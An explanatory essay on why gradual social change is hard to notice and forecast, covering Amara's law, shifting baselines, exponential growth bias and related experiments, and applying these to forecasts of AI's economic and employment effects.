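# Why Slow Social Change Is Hard to Imagine, and What This Means for Forecasts of AI's Long-Run Effects

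## What slow social change is and what people are said to get wrong about it

Slow-timescale change is change in work, customs or institutions that is small in any one year but large over a decade or more. Suppose an employer with 1,000 clerical posts dismisses nobody, but each year cuts 2% of the remaining posts by not replacing people who retire or move on. Twenty posts go in the first year, and slightly fewer each year after that. A local newspaper would not report any single year's loss, but 817 posts remain after ten years, 668 after twenty, and about 545 after thirty, a fall of some 45%.

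Many writers believe that people misjudge changes like this one. Amara's law, a popular saying, holds that people overestimate the effects of new technologies in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that is right, it matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, because much of the public argument about AI concerns the next few years, while its effects on institutions may take decades to show. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises social life, such as courts, schools, firms or marriage. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks. A short horizon is up to about five years, and a long one begins at about ten.

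In the example, school leavers used to enter the firm through the posts that are now missing. With fewer of these posts, the firm recruits graduates instead, and the local college closes its office-skills course. These are second-order effects, which come from how people and organisations respond to a change rather than from the change itself. A real example is the MP3 format, which made recordings small enough to send over a network. According to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, the larger effect came over the next two decades, when subscription streaming reorganised how people produce, find and pay for music.

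AI may also affect employment first through unfilled posts. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, cites a preprint by Stanford researchers on American workers since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment among older workers did not change. This is roughly what we would expect if firms hired fewer beginners and kept their existing staff. Other researchers dispute that AI is the cause.

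### Noticing, imagining and forecasting

People who say that slow change is "hard to see" may mean that it is hard to notice, to imagine or to forecast. Noticing concerns change that has already happened. A clerk who joined a firm thirty years ago may not realise that its clerical staff has nearly halved, but the payroll records would show it. Imagining means picturing a society in which many things have changed together, such as the number of clerks, the schools, the towns and the usual age of marriage. There is no record to check such a picture against, though one can ask how detailed it is and whether its parts fit together. Forecasting means putting a size or a probability on a future change, and a forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives.

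A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Someone can calculate 0.98^30 and still have no idea what it will be like to work in the office that results. Novelists, on the other hand, can picture a future without having to say when it will arrive or how likely it is. The columnist Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, recalls that in 1984 William Gibson's *Neuromancer* pictured a world of linked computers, with profound effects on society. The economist Paul Krugman did give a date when he wrongly predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine.

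A similar split appears among professional forecasters. Luu reviewed several futurists' predictions and put Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10%, but judged him much better than the others on the "big picture". One reviewer's judgement of what counts as the big picture is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that a forecaster can score poorly on specific, dated predictions and still have a fair sense of the general direction.

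Noticing, imagining and forecasting social change are different abilities, but writers often use evidence about one to support a claim about another. A survey in which people misremember how common divorce was in 1990 is evidence about how well they notice change. It is not much evidence about how well they would forecast divorce in 2050. People who cannot picture a changed society may also think it improbable, which would link imagining to forecasting, but this hypothesis needs its own evidence.

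### Bias, ignorance and unpredictability

Forecasts of the distant future are often wrong, but they are biased only if their errors tend to go in one direction. Suppose we ask a group of people, at the start, how many of the 1,000 clerical posts will remain after thirty years, and the actual number turns out to be 545. If their answers average 850, they are 305 too high on average, and the group is biased towards too little change. If the answers range from 200 to 900 but average close to 545, the group has almost no bias, even though most of its members are badly wrong.

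Scatter of that kind can come from ignorance or from real unpredictability. In the case of ignorance, people lack information that somebody else has. A researcher can test for this by telling half the group about the 2% rule. If their answers move close to 545 while the others stay scattered, ignorance caused the scatter. In the case of real unpredictability, the information does not exist yet. The employer might merge with a rival in year twelve, or a new government might pay firms to hire clerks, and no one alive at the start could know. The spread of errors then stays wide however much the forecasters know and however practised they are, so the right response is to give a wide range of answers. A wrong guess about something unpredictable is no sign of bias, though a narrow range around the guess would be a sign of overconfidence.

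The direction of a bias is also not obvious in advance. Someone who knows the 2% rule and multiplies by thirty will overestimate the change, concluding that 60% of the posts disappear, leaving 400.

Finding a consistent bias in predictions requires recording whether each error was too optimistic or too pessimistic, not just counting hits and misses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks does this with his published, dated predictions about technology, using different colours to mark them as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In January 2020, five entries were marked accurate and none were marked too optimistic or too pessimistic, so there was no bias to find yet.

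Showing that forecasters share a bias requires many separate outcomes. If a thousand people forecast unemployment in 2050, their errors will all be measured against the same outcome. One war or one invention could push every error in the same direction, and the result would look exactly like a shared bias. This makes long-run social forecasts hard to study, since history has few independent cases.

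The falling cost of a technology is easier to predict than what society will do with it. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared several mathematical laws of falling cost against data from 62 technologies and concluded that this kind of progress is predictable. Digitopoly argues that nobody in 1995 could have foreseen the commercial internet of 2025, because the knowledge needed to do so did not exist in any one place.

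That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the same column's description of Amara's law as a bias. If the long-run effects of a technology are unforeseeable, forecasts of them should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. They would be consistently too low only if the unforeseen consequences mostly added to the technology's effect and seldom cancelled it. Perhaps they do, but that is an empirical claim, and an inability to foresee the future does not establish it.

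### Amara's law

In the usual wording of Amara's law, the "effect of a technology" is something we tend to overestimate in the short run and underestimate in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an engineer who was for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation in California. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, opens with this wording but gives no date for the quotation.

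Nobody seems to know when Amara first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the widely repeated date of 1978 but cites no source. The website Farnam Street suggests the 1960s but calls the origin unclear. The best testimony comes from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. In an account printed by Ridley, Saffo expects that the first instance is in some report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and is certain that he wrote the idea down in private journals in the mid-1980s. The exact wording is also uncertain. In *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) passed on an email in which Richard Dalton of the institute mentioned "some disagreement" about it among colleagues.

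The idea is older than its name. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. According to the quotation collection WIST (2023), Bill Gates used two years and ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. Saffo traces vaguer forms to the early 1900s and credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting. Saffo adds that Amara regarded it as a heuristic, did not name it, and was a little uncomfortable when other people did.

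Amara's modesty about this seems right. The sentence doesn't specify how long the short run and the long run are, how to measure "effect", or who "we" are. Other writers have filled these gaps in conflicting ways. Ridley thinks that we expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Gates thought that people underestimate what ten years will bring, so the two versions of the law predict opposite errors for a ten-year forecast. Ridley offers Krugman's prediction as an illustration, but it looked seven years ahead and was far too low, which fits Gates's version better than Ridley's.

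It is unclear whose errors the law describes. It could mean that one person, forecasting on a single day, overestimates an invention's effects over five years and underestimates them over twenty. Or it could mean that public opinion changes over time, with people excited when an invention appears, impatient when little happens, and dismissive shortly before it spreads. In that case, the people who underestimate the long-run effects in year ten may not be the ones who were excited in year one. Ridley mostly tells the story in this second way. The first reading could be tested with dated forecasts that each cover both horizons, and the second with repeated opinion surveys.

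The mood reading of Amara's law also requires a way to tell which stage of the mood swing we are in, and the law doesn't provide one. In *Amara's Law and Its Place in the Future of Tech*, Lin (2024) inferred that September that generative AI was probably heading for a slump in expectations. Someone else could have cited the law that same month as a reason to expect more of AI than people disappointed by it did.

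The choice of examples is another problem. Ridley's include electricity, the steam locomotive and the internet, all of which succeeded. If a technology failed, people may have overestimated its short-run effects, but they would not have underestimated its long-run effects. Lin's own article includes a case close to this, the social network MySpace, which sold for $580 million in 2005 and for $35 million six years later. Nobody now thinks that people in 2005 expected too little of it. A fair test would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would matter, and we can only approximate such a list from the historical record.

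### Two claims about AI

Two claims about AI's effect on society deserve testing against evidence. The first, an application of Amara's law, is that AI's effects will be smaller than people expect in the next few years and larger than they expect over the following decades. The second is that AI could bring about decades' worth of change in years.

Something close to the first claim has respectable support in economics. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones thinks that AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well raise economic growth. But he also expects "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do, to slow any acceleration by limiting what the whole economy can produce. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth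 Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones, highlights one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which the calculation takes to be half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19% over a few decades.

Jones's argument supports a small effect soon and a large one later, but it does not by itself show that the first will be smaller than expected or the second larger, because people expect very different things. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts AI researchers and chief executives, who foresee large effects on growth within decades or even years, with economists' papers that suggest output only 4% higher by 2040, a gain equal to about two years of growth at the historical rate. A moderate boost over the next decade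 would be less than the researchers expect but more than the economists do. Expectations also change over time. Economists used to dismiss the threat to jobs, but according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, the profession has begun to take it seriously as a prospect, though it still sees little disruption in the data. Any test of the claim therefore has to specify whose expectations it uses and when they held them.

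The argument that AI will compress social change into less time rests on how fast AI is progressing and how many fields it affects. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles to move into, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once. Tawil also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who instead expect transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

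The two claims differ most about the next five years. Both allow for a very different society by 2050, and both could turn out false if AI's effects stay small throughout. In the example of the clerical posts, losing 2% a year takes thirty years to remove 45% of the posts. To lose the same share in five years, the employer would have to leave about 11% of the remaining posts unfilled every year, or 114 in the first year instead of 20. An employer with high turnover might manage that without dismissing anyone, but the staff would almost certainly notice.

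## Theories of why slow change is hard to notice and imagine

People may misjudge slow change because of faults in their memory, arithmetic or imagination. They may also misjudge it because a social cause can operate for decades before it has any visible effect. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they do not all predict the same mistake, and some predict only that forecasts will be unreliable.

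### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state of the sea. If fish decline over several careers, each generation measures the loss from a lower starting point, and nobody measures the total loss. A firm that starts with 1,000 clerical posts and cuts 2% of the remaining posts each year would produce the same effect. A clerk who joins in year 15 finds 739 posts. By year 30, when 545 remain, this clerk has seen 194 posts disappear, although the firm has lost 455.

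*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes generational amnesia, in which older and younger people have different views of how much has changed, from personal amnesia, in which one person's impression of a change does not match what happened. Suppose the number of clerical posts falls by a steady 2% a year. A clerk who accurately remembers only the last fifteen years, when posts fell from 739 to 545, can calculate that rate and correctly forecast that about 403 will remain after another fifteen. A clerk who wrongly remembers starting with 600 would calculate a decline of only 0.6% a year and expect 495. A faulty memory can therefore bias a forecast towards too little change, while a short but accurate one need not distort it if the rate of change is steady.

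Organisations can overlook an older baseline even when records of it exist. The same paper describes the Dogger Bank, a protected area of the North Sea whose ecology has changed vastly since the early nineteenth century. When the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives for the area in 2012, it used data from the previous ten years.

A good deal of evidence indicates that baselines differ between generations. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages see their natural environment. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 gave a clear result one way or the other. In 55 of the 64, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they thought of a healthier environment as normal or reported more change. In Italy, Veneroni and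 Fernandes found that the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

The review counted only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical significance. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. More seriously, some of the studies asked only how much change people had noticed. A farmer of 60 has lived through more change than a farmer of 25, so their answers may differ and both be correct. The review is therefore good evidence that generations start from different baselines, but weaker evidence that anyone is mistaken. It also covers only the natural environment. Baselines for institutions should be easier to recover, because institutions leave behind laws, payrolls and census returns.

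### Compounding

People may also see each year's change correctly and combine the years wrongly. Suppose an event has the same chance f of happening every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance that it happens at least once in T years is then

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, illustrate the formula with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war is 99% in one year but 0.99^100, or 36.6%, over a hundred years, which leaves a 63.4% chance of at least one war.

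They also describe two shortcuts that people may use instead. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, as though war were certain, while averaging them gives 1%, as though a century were no more dangerous than a year. Adding overstates the risk because it counts a century with two wars twice. The two shortcuts differ greatly in accuracy over shorter periods.

| Years | Compounding (correct) | Adding | Averaging |
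|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

For an event this rare, adding does little harm within 25 years, while averaging is badly wrong within five.

Averaging is an extreme case of temporal-scope insensitivity, which means giving an event nearly the same probability whether the period is 5 years or 25. Tetlock and colleagues think this insensitivity comes from how people form the judgement. When people are asked for the probability that a country will build a nuclear weapon, they may instead judge how strongly the country is inclined to build one, which does not depend on the length of the period. They then turn that judgement into a probability for the first five years, anchor on it, and adjust too little for longer periods. A forecaster might say 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for twenty-five. The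 political forecasters in the study raised their estimates for longer periods, but often by less than the formula requires.

This does not always make long-range forecasts too low. If the true chance over five years is 17%, compounding gives 61% over twenty-five. The forecaster who said 50% for five years and 60% for twenty-five is far too high on the first forecast but almost exactly right on the second. Tetlock and colleagues point out that such errors can offset each other, so a good long-range score does not prove good reasoning.

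A flat set of answers can also be partly justified, because the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the chance for next year is still 1%. But the chance over a century is 43% instead of 63%, because there is a 50% chance that the event can never happen. Uncertainty about the yearly risk therefore lowers long-run probabilities, but nowhere near to 1%.

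The formula deals with events that happen or don't. For quantities that change by a percentage each year, adding up the yearly changes instead of compounding them overstates decline, as it did with the clerical posts, and understates growth. An industry that expands by 3% a year is 143% larger after thirty years, but adding up thirty increases of 3% gives only 90%. Psychologists call this underestimation of growth exponential growth bias and have run many experiments on it.

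### Picturing a distant society

Construal-level theory is the best-known theory of how people picture distant events. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, proposed that the further away an event is, the more people picture it through a few general features that seem essential, and the less through concrete details. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, people think of well-dressed guests celebrating a couple's love, while the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

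Trope and Liberman believe that people learn to think about distant events in general terms because the details of an event usually become available only as it approaches. People then keep doing so even when they know as much about a distant event as about a near one.

The theory's main prediction about forecasting is that people may feel as sure about the distant future as about the near future, or surer, despite knowing less about it. This can happen when they leave out details and context, which often make people doubt a prediction. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the near and distant future*, reported four studies that fit this. In one, participants used a theory to predict the results of psychological experiments, and were more confident when they expected the experiments to take place later. In the other three, participants predicted how well they would do on a test.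 When the test was far off, they based their predictions on their general knowledge of a subject such as history and disregarded whether the questions would be multiple choice.

Someone who pictures the courts of 2050 as "judges assisted by AI" has left out appeals, legal aid, the training of young lawyers and the cost of replacing the filing system. Some of these details would slow the change, and others would make it larger than that person imagines. Construal-level theory therefore gives a reason to expect people to be overconfident about distant societies, but it doesn't predict whether they will expect too little change or too much.

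The evidence for the theory's central claim has become much weaker. The usual test is a questionnaire that offers an abstract and a concrete description of each everyday action, such as "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine such actions taking place either tomorrow or next year, and those who imagined next year chose far more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size was 0.92, meaning the gap between the two groups' averages was nearly as large as the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, reports an effect of 0.28 from a similar test on 485 students, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Calderon and colleagues then repeated the 1998 test on 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08,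 or on average about a third of one extra abstract answer out of nineteen.

All three studies compared tomorrow with next year. A gap of decades might have a larger effect, but these results don't show that. Pictures of societies in the distant future may well lack detail for the simpler reason that most of the details do not exist yet.

People also tend to imagine one thing changing while the rest of society stays fixed. When they think about a town's clerical firm thirty years ahead, they may picture today's town with fewer office jobs and many unemployed school leavers. But by then the local college would be teaching something else, and some of the young people would have moved away or trained for other work. People who leave out these adjustments overestimate the hardship and miss how much else has changed.

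This habit fails over long periods because changes can combine in many ways. Suppose ten developments, such as a rise in the retirement age, a new railway line or a law on automated decisions, could each happen or not. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Someone who considers the developments one at a time looks at only eleven of these, namely the present and the ten cases with a single change.

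Suppose there are ten possible developments, and people imagine only eleven futures: one in which none of them happens, and ten in which exactly one does. Over a short period, these are enough. If each development has a 2% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others, there is a 98% chance that no more than one happens in the first year. Over 25 years, each has a 40% chance of happening, and the chance that no more than one happens is about 5%. People who imagine next year in this way will nearly always be right that at most one development happens, and may see no reason to think differently about 2050.

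Developments interact, so their combined effect can be very different from the sum of their separate effects. This makes it even harder to tell whether a forecast that considers one change at a time will overestimate or underestimate that change's effects, because the changes it leaves out may strengthen or cancel them.

### Slow causes and hidden opinions

The way social causes work could mislead even a person with a perfect memory and good arithmetic. The political scientist Paul Pierson has argued that social science overlooks slow processes because it mostly studies short periods. He distinguishes the time a cause takes to build up from the time its outcome takes to unfold. The pressure that causes an earthquake builds for centuries, and the earthquake itself lasts minutes. A meteorite strike is over at once, but the extinctions it causes continue for a long time. A researcher who studied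 only the few years around either event would miss most of the earthquake's buildup or most of the extinctions.

Some of Pierson's slow causes are cumulative, like the ageing of a population, which is steady but changes little in any one year. Others have no visible effect until they cross a threshold. Suppose that the college's office-skills course has 20 students, that enrolment falls by 2% a year along with the number of clerical posts, and that the college closes any course with fewer than 15. The course runs for fourteen years and closes in the fifteenth. A forecast based only on the course's survival up to then would have missed the closure, and people explaining it afterwards might blame something that happened in year fifteen, such as the arrival of a new principal.

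Pierson also describes causal chains, in which one change leads to another, which leads to a third, with years between them. People who look at too short a period can miss real changes of this kind. Chains can also make imaginary changes look more likely than they are, because a reader who finds every step of a long scenario plausible may well overrate the whole. If each link has an 80% chance of leading to the next, a chain of five links has only a 33% chance of reaching its end.

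The economist Timur Kuran has studied changes of opinion that nobody can see. People who privately dislike a custom or a government may support it in public because they fear the consequences of dissent, and each will speak out only after a certain number of others have. Suppose ten colleagues all dislike an office rule. One will object regardless. Two will each object once two others have, and the other seven will each wait for a different number of objectors, from three up to nine. At first, one person objects and nobody joins in. But if one of the people waiting for two objectors becomes willing to follow just one, that person objects too, and the rest then join one by one until all ten have objected.

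Open objections would rise from 10% to 100%, although only one person had changed, and only slightly. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everybody, including their opponents. Private opinion can drift for decades without showing up in what people tell each other, so observers will tend to underestimate the change. But the theory doesn't predict whether or when hidden opinion will surface. If nobody's willingness to speak had shifted, the ten colleagues might have put up with the rule until they retired.

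Laws and customs may also trail the technologies they govern. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was already injuring large numbers of American workers in the late nineteenth century, but most states passed laws to compensate them only after 1910. An observer in 1890 might have expected reform too soon if they judged by the machines, or not at all if they judged by existing laws.

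Cultural lag is easier to illustrate than to measure. Measuring how long a law has lagged requires deciding when it should have changed, and people who disagree about what the law should be will disagree about that too. The theory also provides no general figure for the length of a lag, which a forecaster would need.

### Friction and accumulation

In a Digitopoly column on Amara's law, the economist Shane Greenstein traces each half of the law to something technologists leave out. They overestimate short-run effects because they leave out friction. A product that works in the laboratory must still get through procurement, compatibility checks, staff training and resistance from people with settled routines. One of his examples is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists were won over by coloured overlays they could show to patients, not by help with diagnosis,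 because many patients accept a diagnosis but never have the tooth filled. The company learned this only by dealing with dentists, and changed its design.

Greenstein argues that technologists thinking about the long run overlook how improvements accumulate. Once people overcome the frictions, thousands of firms and users experiment in parallel, copy what works and build on each other's results. Napster, an early file-sharing service, showed that people wanted music over the internet, but it had no licences and no workable way to charge. Licensing arrangements, Apple's iTunes shop, faster mobile networks and the habit of paying by subscription came later and from different places, and nobody designed the combination.

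Greenstein traces both errors to one habit: attending to the technology and ignoring the economic system that adopts it. The column applies this to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Early expectations are about the models' direct effects, such as faster computation and better comprehension. The long-run effects will depend on how firms reorganise and what new kinds of work appear, which Greenstein thinks nobody can forecast.

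The argument about friction is more convincing than the argument about accumulation. A plan includes only the steps its designers know about, and forgotten steps nearly always add time, so plans tend to underestimate how long things take. The argument about accumulation covers only the technologies whose frictions people eventually overcome. Greenstein also attributes the bias to technologists working from a shared early picture, so it may not extend to economists, or to members of the public who never saw the prototype.

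The pattern that Amara's law describes, in which people overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, can also arise simply because they expect linear growth when growth compounds. Suppose that 1% of firms use a new tool and that the share grows by 30% a year, while observers expect it to rise by 2 percentage points a year. After five years, the observers expect 11%, but the real share is under 4%. After ten years, they expect 21%, and it is 14%. After fifteen, they expect 31%, and it is 51%.

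This version also helps explain why people disagree about where the short run ends. In the example, overestimation turns into underestimation between years twelve and thirteen. If the observers had been less excited and expected only 1 point a year, the change would have happened between years eight and nine. If adoption had stalled at 10% of firms, the excited observers would have kept overestimating it indefinitely.

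### Which way the theories point

These theories imply different kinds of error, so they do not support a general rule that people underestimate long-run change. Faulty memories, averaged risks and straight-line guesses about growth should make forecasts too low, as should thresholds when people extrapolate from the quiet years before a threshold is crossed. Forgetting friction and lags should make forecasts too high, at least in the short run, as should long scenarios in which every step sounds plausible. Construal-level theory, Kuran's hidden opinions and the 1,024 combinations mostly imply that forecasts will vary widely and that people will be overconfident in them.

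There are so many proposed mechanisms that any forecasting error is easy to explain after the fact. For example, averaging can explain a forecast that was too low, and friction one that was too high. Finding that people expect little change by 2050 would not show that they were wrong, or which mechanism led them to expect it.

Experiments can separate some of the mechanisms. Showing people the old payroll should improve forecasts based on faulty memory, but not those based on averaging. Asking people for a yearly probability and compounding it for them should correct the averaging, but not the faulty memory. Neither would help much with hidden opinion, because the ten colleagues do not know how many of the others are waiting to object.

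## Experiments and field data on how people read gradual trends

To test how well people notice or extrapolate gradual change, researchers usually show them a graph or a list of numbers, because then they know exactly how much has changed. Most of these experiments concern the climate, epidemics or money. Hardly any concern institutions, so they apply to social change only by analogy.

### Winter temperatures and frozen lakes

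People in Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate on the local lake. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of their project, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, learned from newspaper archives and long-term residents that skating there had declined sharply over a century. The town had no dramatic floods or wildfires, but residents felt the loss of the ice. Liu and several colleagues wondered whether people notice a warming climate more easily when they see it as a series of yes-or-no facts.

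In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 people in the United States about an invented town with cold winters and a lake. About half of them saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The rest saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with the same correlation, so that the trend in each was equally strong relative to the year-to-year variation. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.6 for the temperature graphs and 7.5 for the lake graphs.

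People who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had risen more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The difference in impact ratings appeared again in a replication with 440 people, and also when a trend line made the rise in temperature obvious. With records from five real lakes, the average impact ratings were 7.8 for the lake graphs and 6.7 for the temperature graphs.

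These ratings show that equally strong trends can make different impressions. They don't show that people who look at temperatures underestimate the change, because there is no correct answer to how affected a town is on a scale from 1 to 10. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 398 people whether they could see a changepoint, meaning a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern. The correct answer was no, because the underlying trend was steady in every graph. But 56% of the temperature group and 73% of the lake group said they saw one, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. The question was loosely worded, and some people may have said yes because of a single odd winter.

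Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a Bayesian model, which compares possible explanations by how probable each makes the data. Suppose that the lake froze with probability θ₁ each winter up to year i, and with probability θ₂ afterwards. If x₁ to x_N are the results of N winters, then

P(shift after year i | record) ∝ P(shift after year i) × [P(x₁|θ₁) × … × P(x_i|θ₁)] × [P(x_{i+1}|θ₂) × … × P(x_N|θ₂)]

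The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If no year seems more likely than another in advance, the first term on the right is the same for every year, so the result depends only on the data.

Suppose a lake froze in the first three of eight winters, stayed open in the fourth, froze in the fifth, and stayed open in the last three. Suppose also that the chance of freezing was 80% before a sudden shift and 20% after it. If the shift came after the third or the fifth winter, seven of the eight winters turned out the likelier way. Any other timing fits at most six winters, and each extra misfit makes an explanation four times less probable. The third and fifth winters therefore get 35% of the probability each, compared with 14% if all seven possible years were equally probable. A lake whose chance of freezing fell a little every winter could easily produce the same record, but the calculation would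 still favor a sudden shift near the middle.

The same drift looks different in temperature data. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a winter slightly warmer than the old average or slightly cooler than the new one is unremarkable. Many years therefore fit the data about equally well as the point of change, and the model treats the drift as ordinary variance. When the researchers set the variance in the model well below its true value, the model also began to identify particular years in the temperature data.

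The model assumes a single shift and divides probability among its possible dates, so it better explains why people agree on the date than why they believe in a shift at all. The illusion also seems to account for only a small part of the difference in ratings. In the second experiment, people who saw a shift rated the impact 0.7 to 1 point higher than others shown the same kind of graph. The share of people who saw a shift was only 17 percentage points higher in the lake group, which would raise that group's average by less than 0.2 points, but the two groups' averages differed by almost 0.8.

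People may also find yes-or-no graphs easier to read, or they may mind losing their skating more than they mind a milder winter. The team tested the second, emotional explanation on 200 people by relabelling the lake data as above or below 29°F. The new labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was obvious.

### When unusual weather stops drawing comment

Liu's participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes, but the residents of a real town live through one winter at a time and may get used to each. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted each county's weekly posts about weather and compared that week's temperature with the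 county's average for the same time of year in 1981–1990.

People posted more about the weather when it was unusual. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra posts, but not in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. The posts cover less than three years, too short a period to track a five-year decline in interest in any one county, so the researchers inferred the decline by comparing counties with different recent temperatures.

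The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and especially two to four years earlier. This baseline shifts much faster than one generation replaces another. When temperatures rise steadily, it lags behind them by a constant amount. If the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and the baseline is four years old on average, the weather will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal in both 2030 and 2090, although the climate will have warmed by 3°C in between. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections for a high-emissions future and found that 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

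The researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, to check whether people stop commenting on cold weather because they have adapted to it, for instance by insulating their homes. Unusual cold made these posts more negative, and so did unusual heat in humid places. Both effects remained after five to ten years of exposure, so people seem to still mind these conditions even though they have stopped talking about them.

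Someone who no longer posts about the cold on social media may still know that winters used to be milder. Interest in humid heat seemed to fade even faster than interest in cold, but the estimates were less precise and became very uncertain when the researchers included dry heat. The study also covers only average temperatures, and the researchers think storms, droughts and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

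### Underestimating compound growth

It is easier to notice that something has grown than to work out how large it will become. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extrapolate a series of numbers that grew exponentially, and 90% of them gave less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people in these experiments behaved as though growth were exponential but much too slow. For a series that follows e^(bx), their answers fitted e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 treats a quantity that doubles every year as though it grew by 15% a year, so they expect it to be four times as large after ten years, when it will be 1,024 times as large.

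More recent experiments find the same bias, though its size varies greatly with the task. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases of an infectious disease there would be if it spread at a given speed. The correct answers are the numbers that 974 cases would grow to in 30 days. Some participants saw the speed as a daily percentage, and others as a doubling time.

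| Speed of growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share showing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

At 26% growth a day, 974 cases become about a million after 30 days (974 × 1.26^30). A straight line would add 253 cases, or 26% of 974, every day and reach only about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 is above the straight line but corresponds to growth of only 9.5% a day. Doubling times help because they make the calculation manageable. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, and a patient person can double 974 ten times. With doubling times, the median answer was about a quarter of the correct one, instead of about one sixty-sixth.

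Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases people would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. The median answer was 8,600, and the correct answer is 986,330. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a related experiment in which 66% of those who saw percentages gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for the two rates. These participants underestimated the effect of changing the rate by more than their errors in forecasting growth can explain. This could matter for policies on slow change, since many work by changing a yearly rate.

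The bias also affects what people believe about the recent past. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. The average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. This is the pattern that Amara's law describes, but over less than a week. As the paper's title indicates, correcting this error made people more willing to support social distancing.

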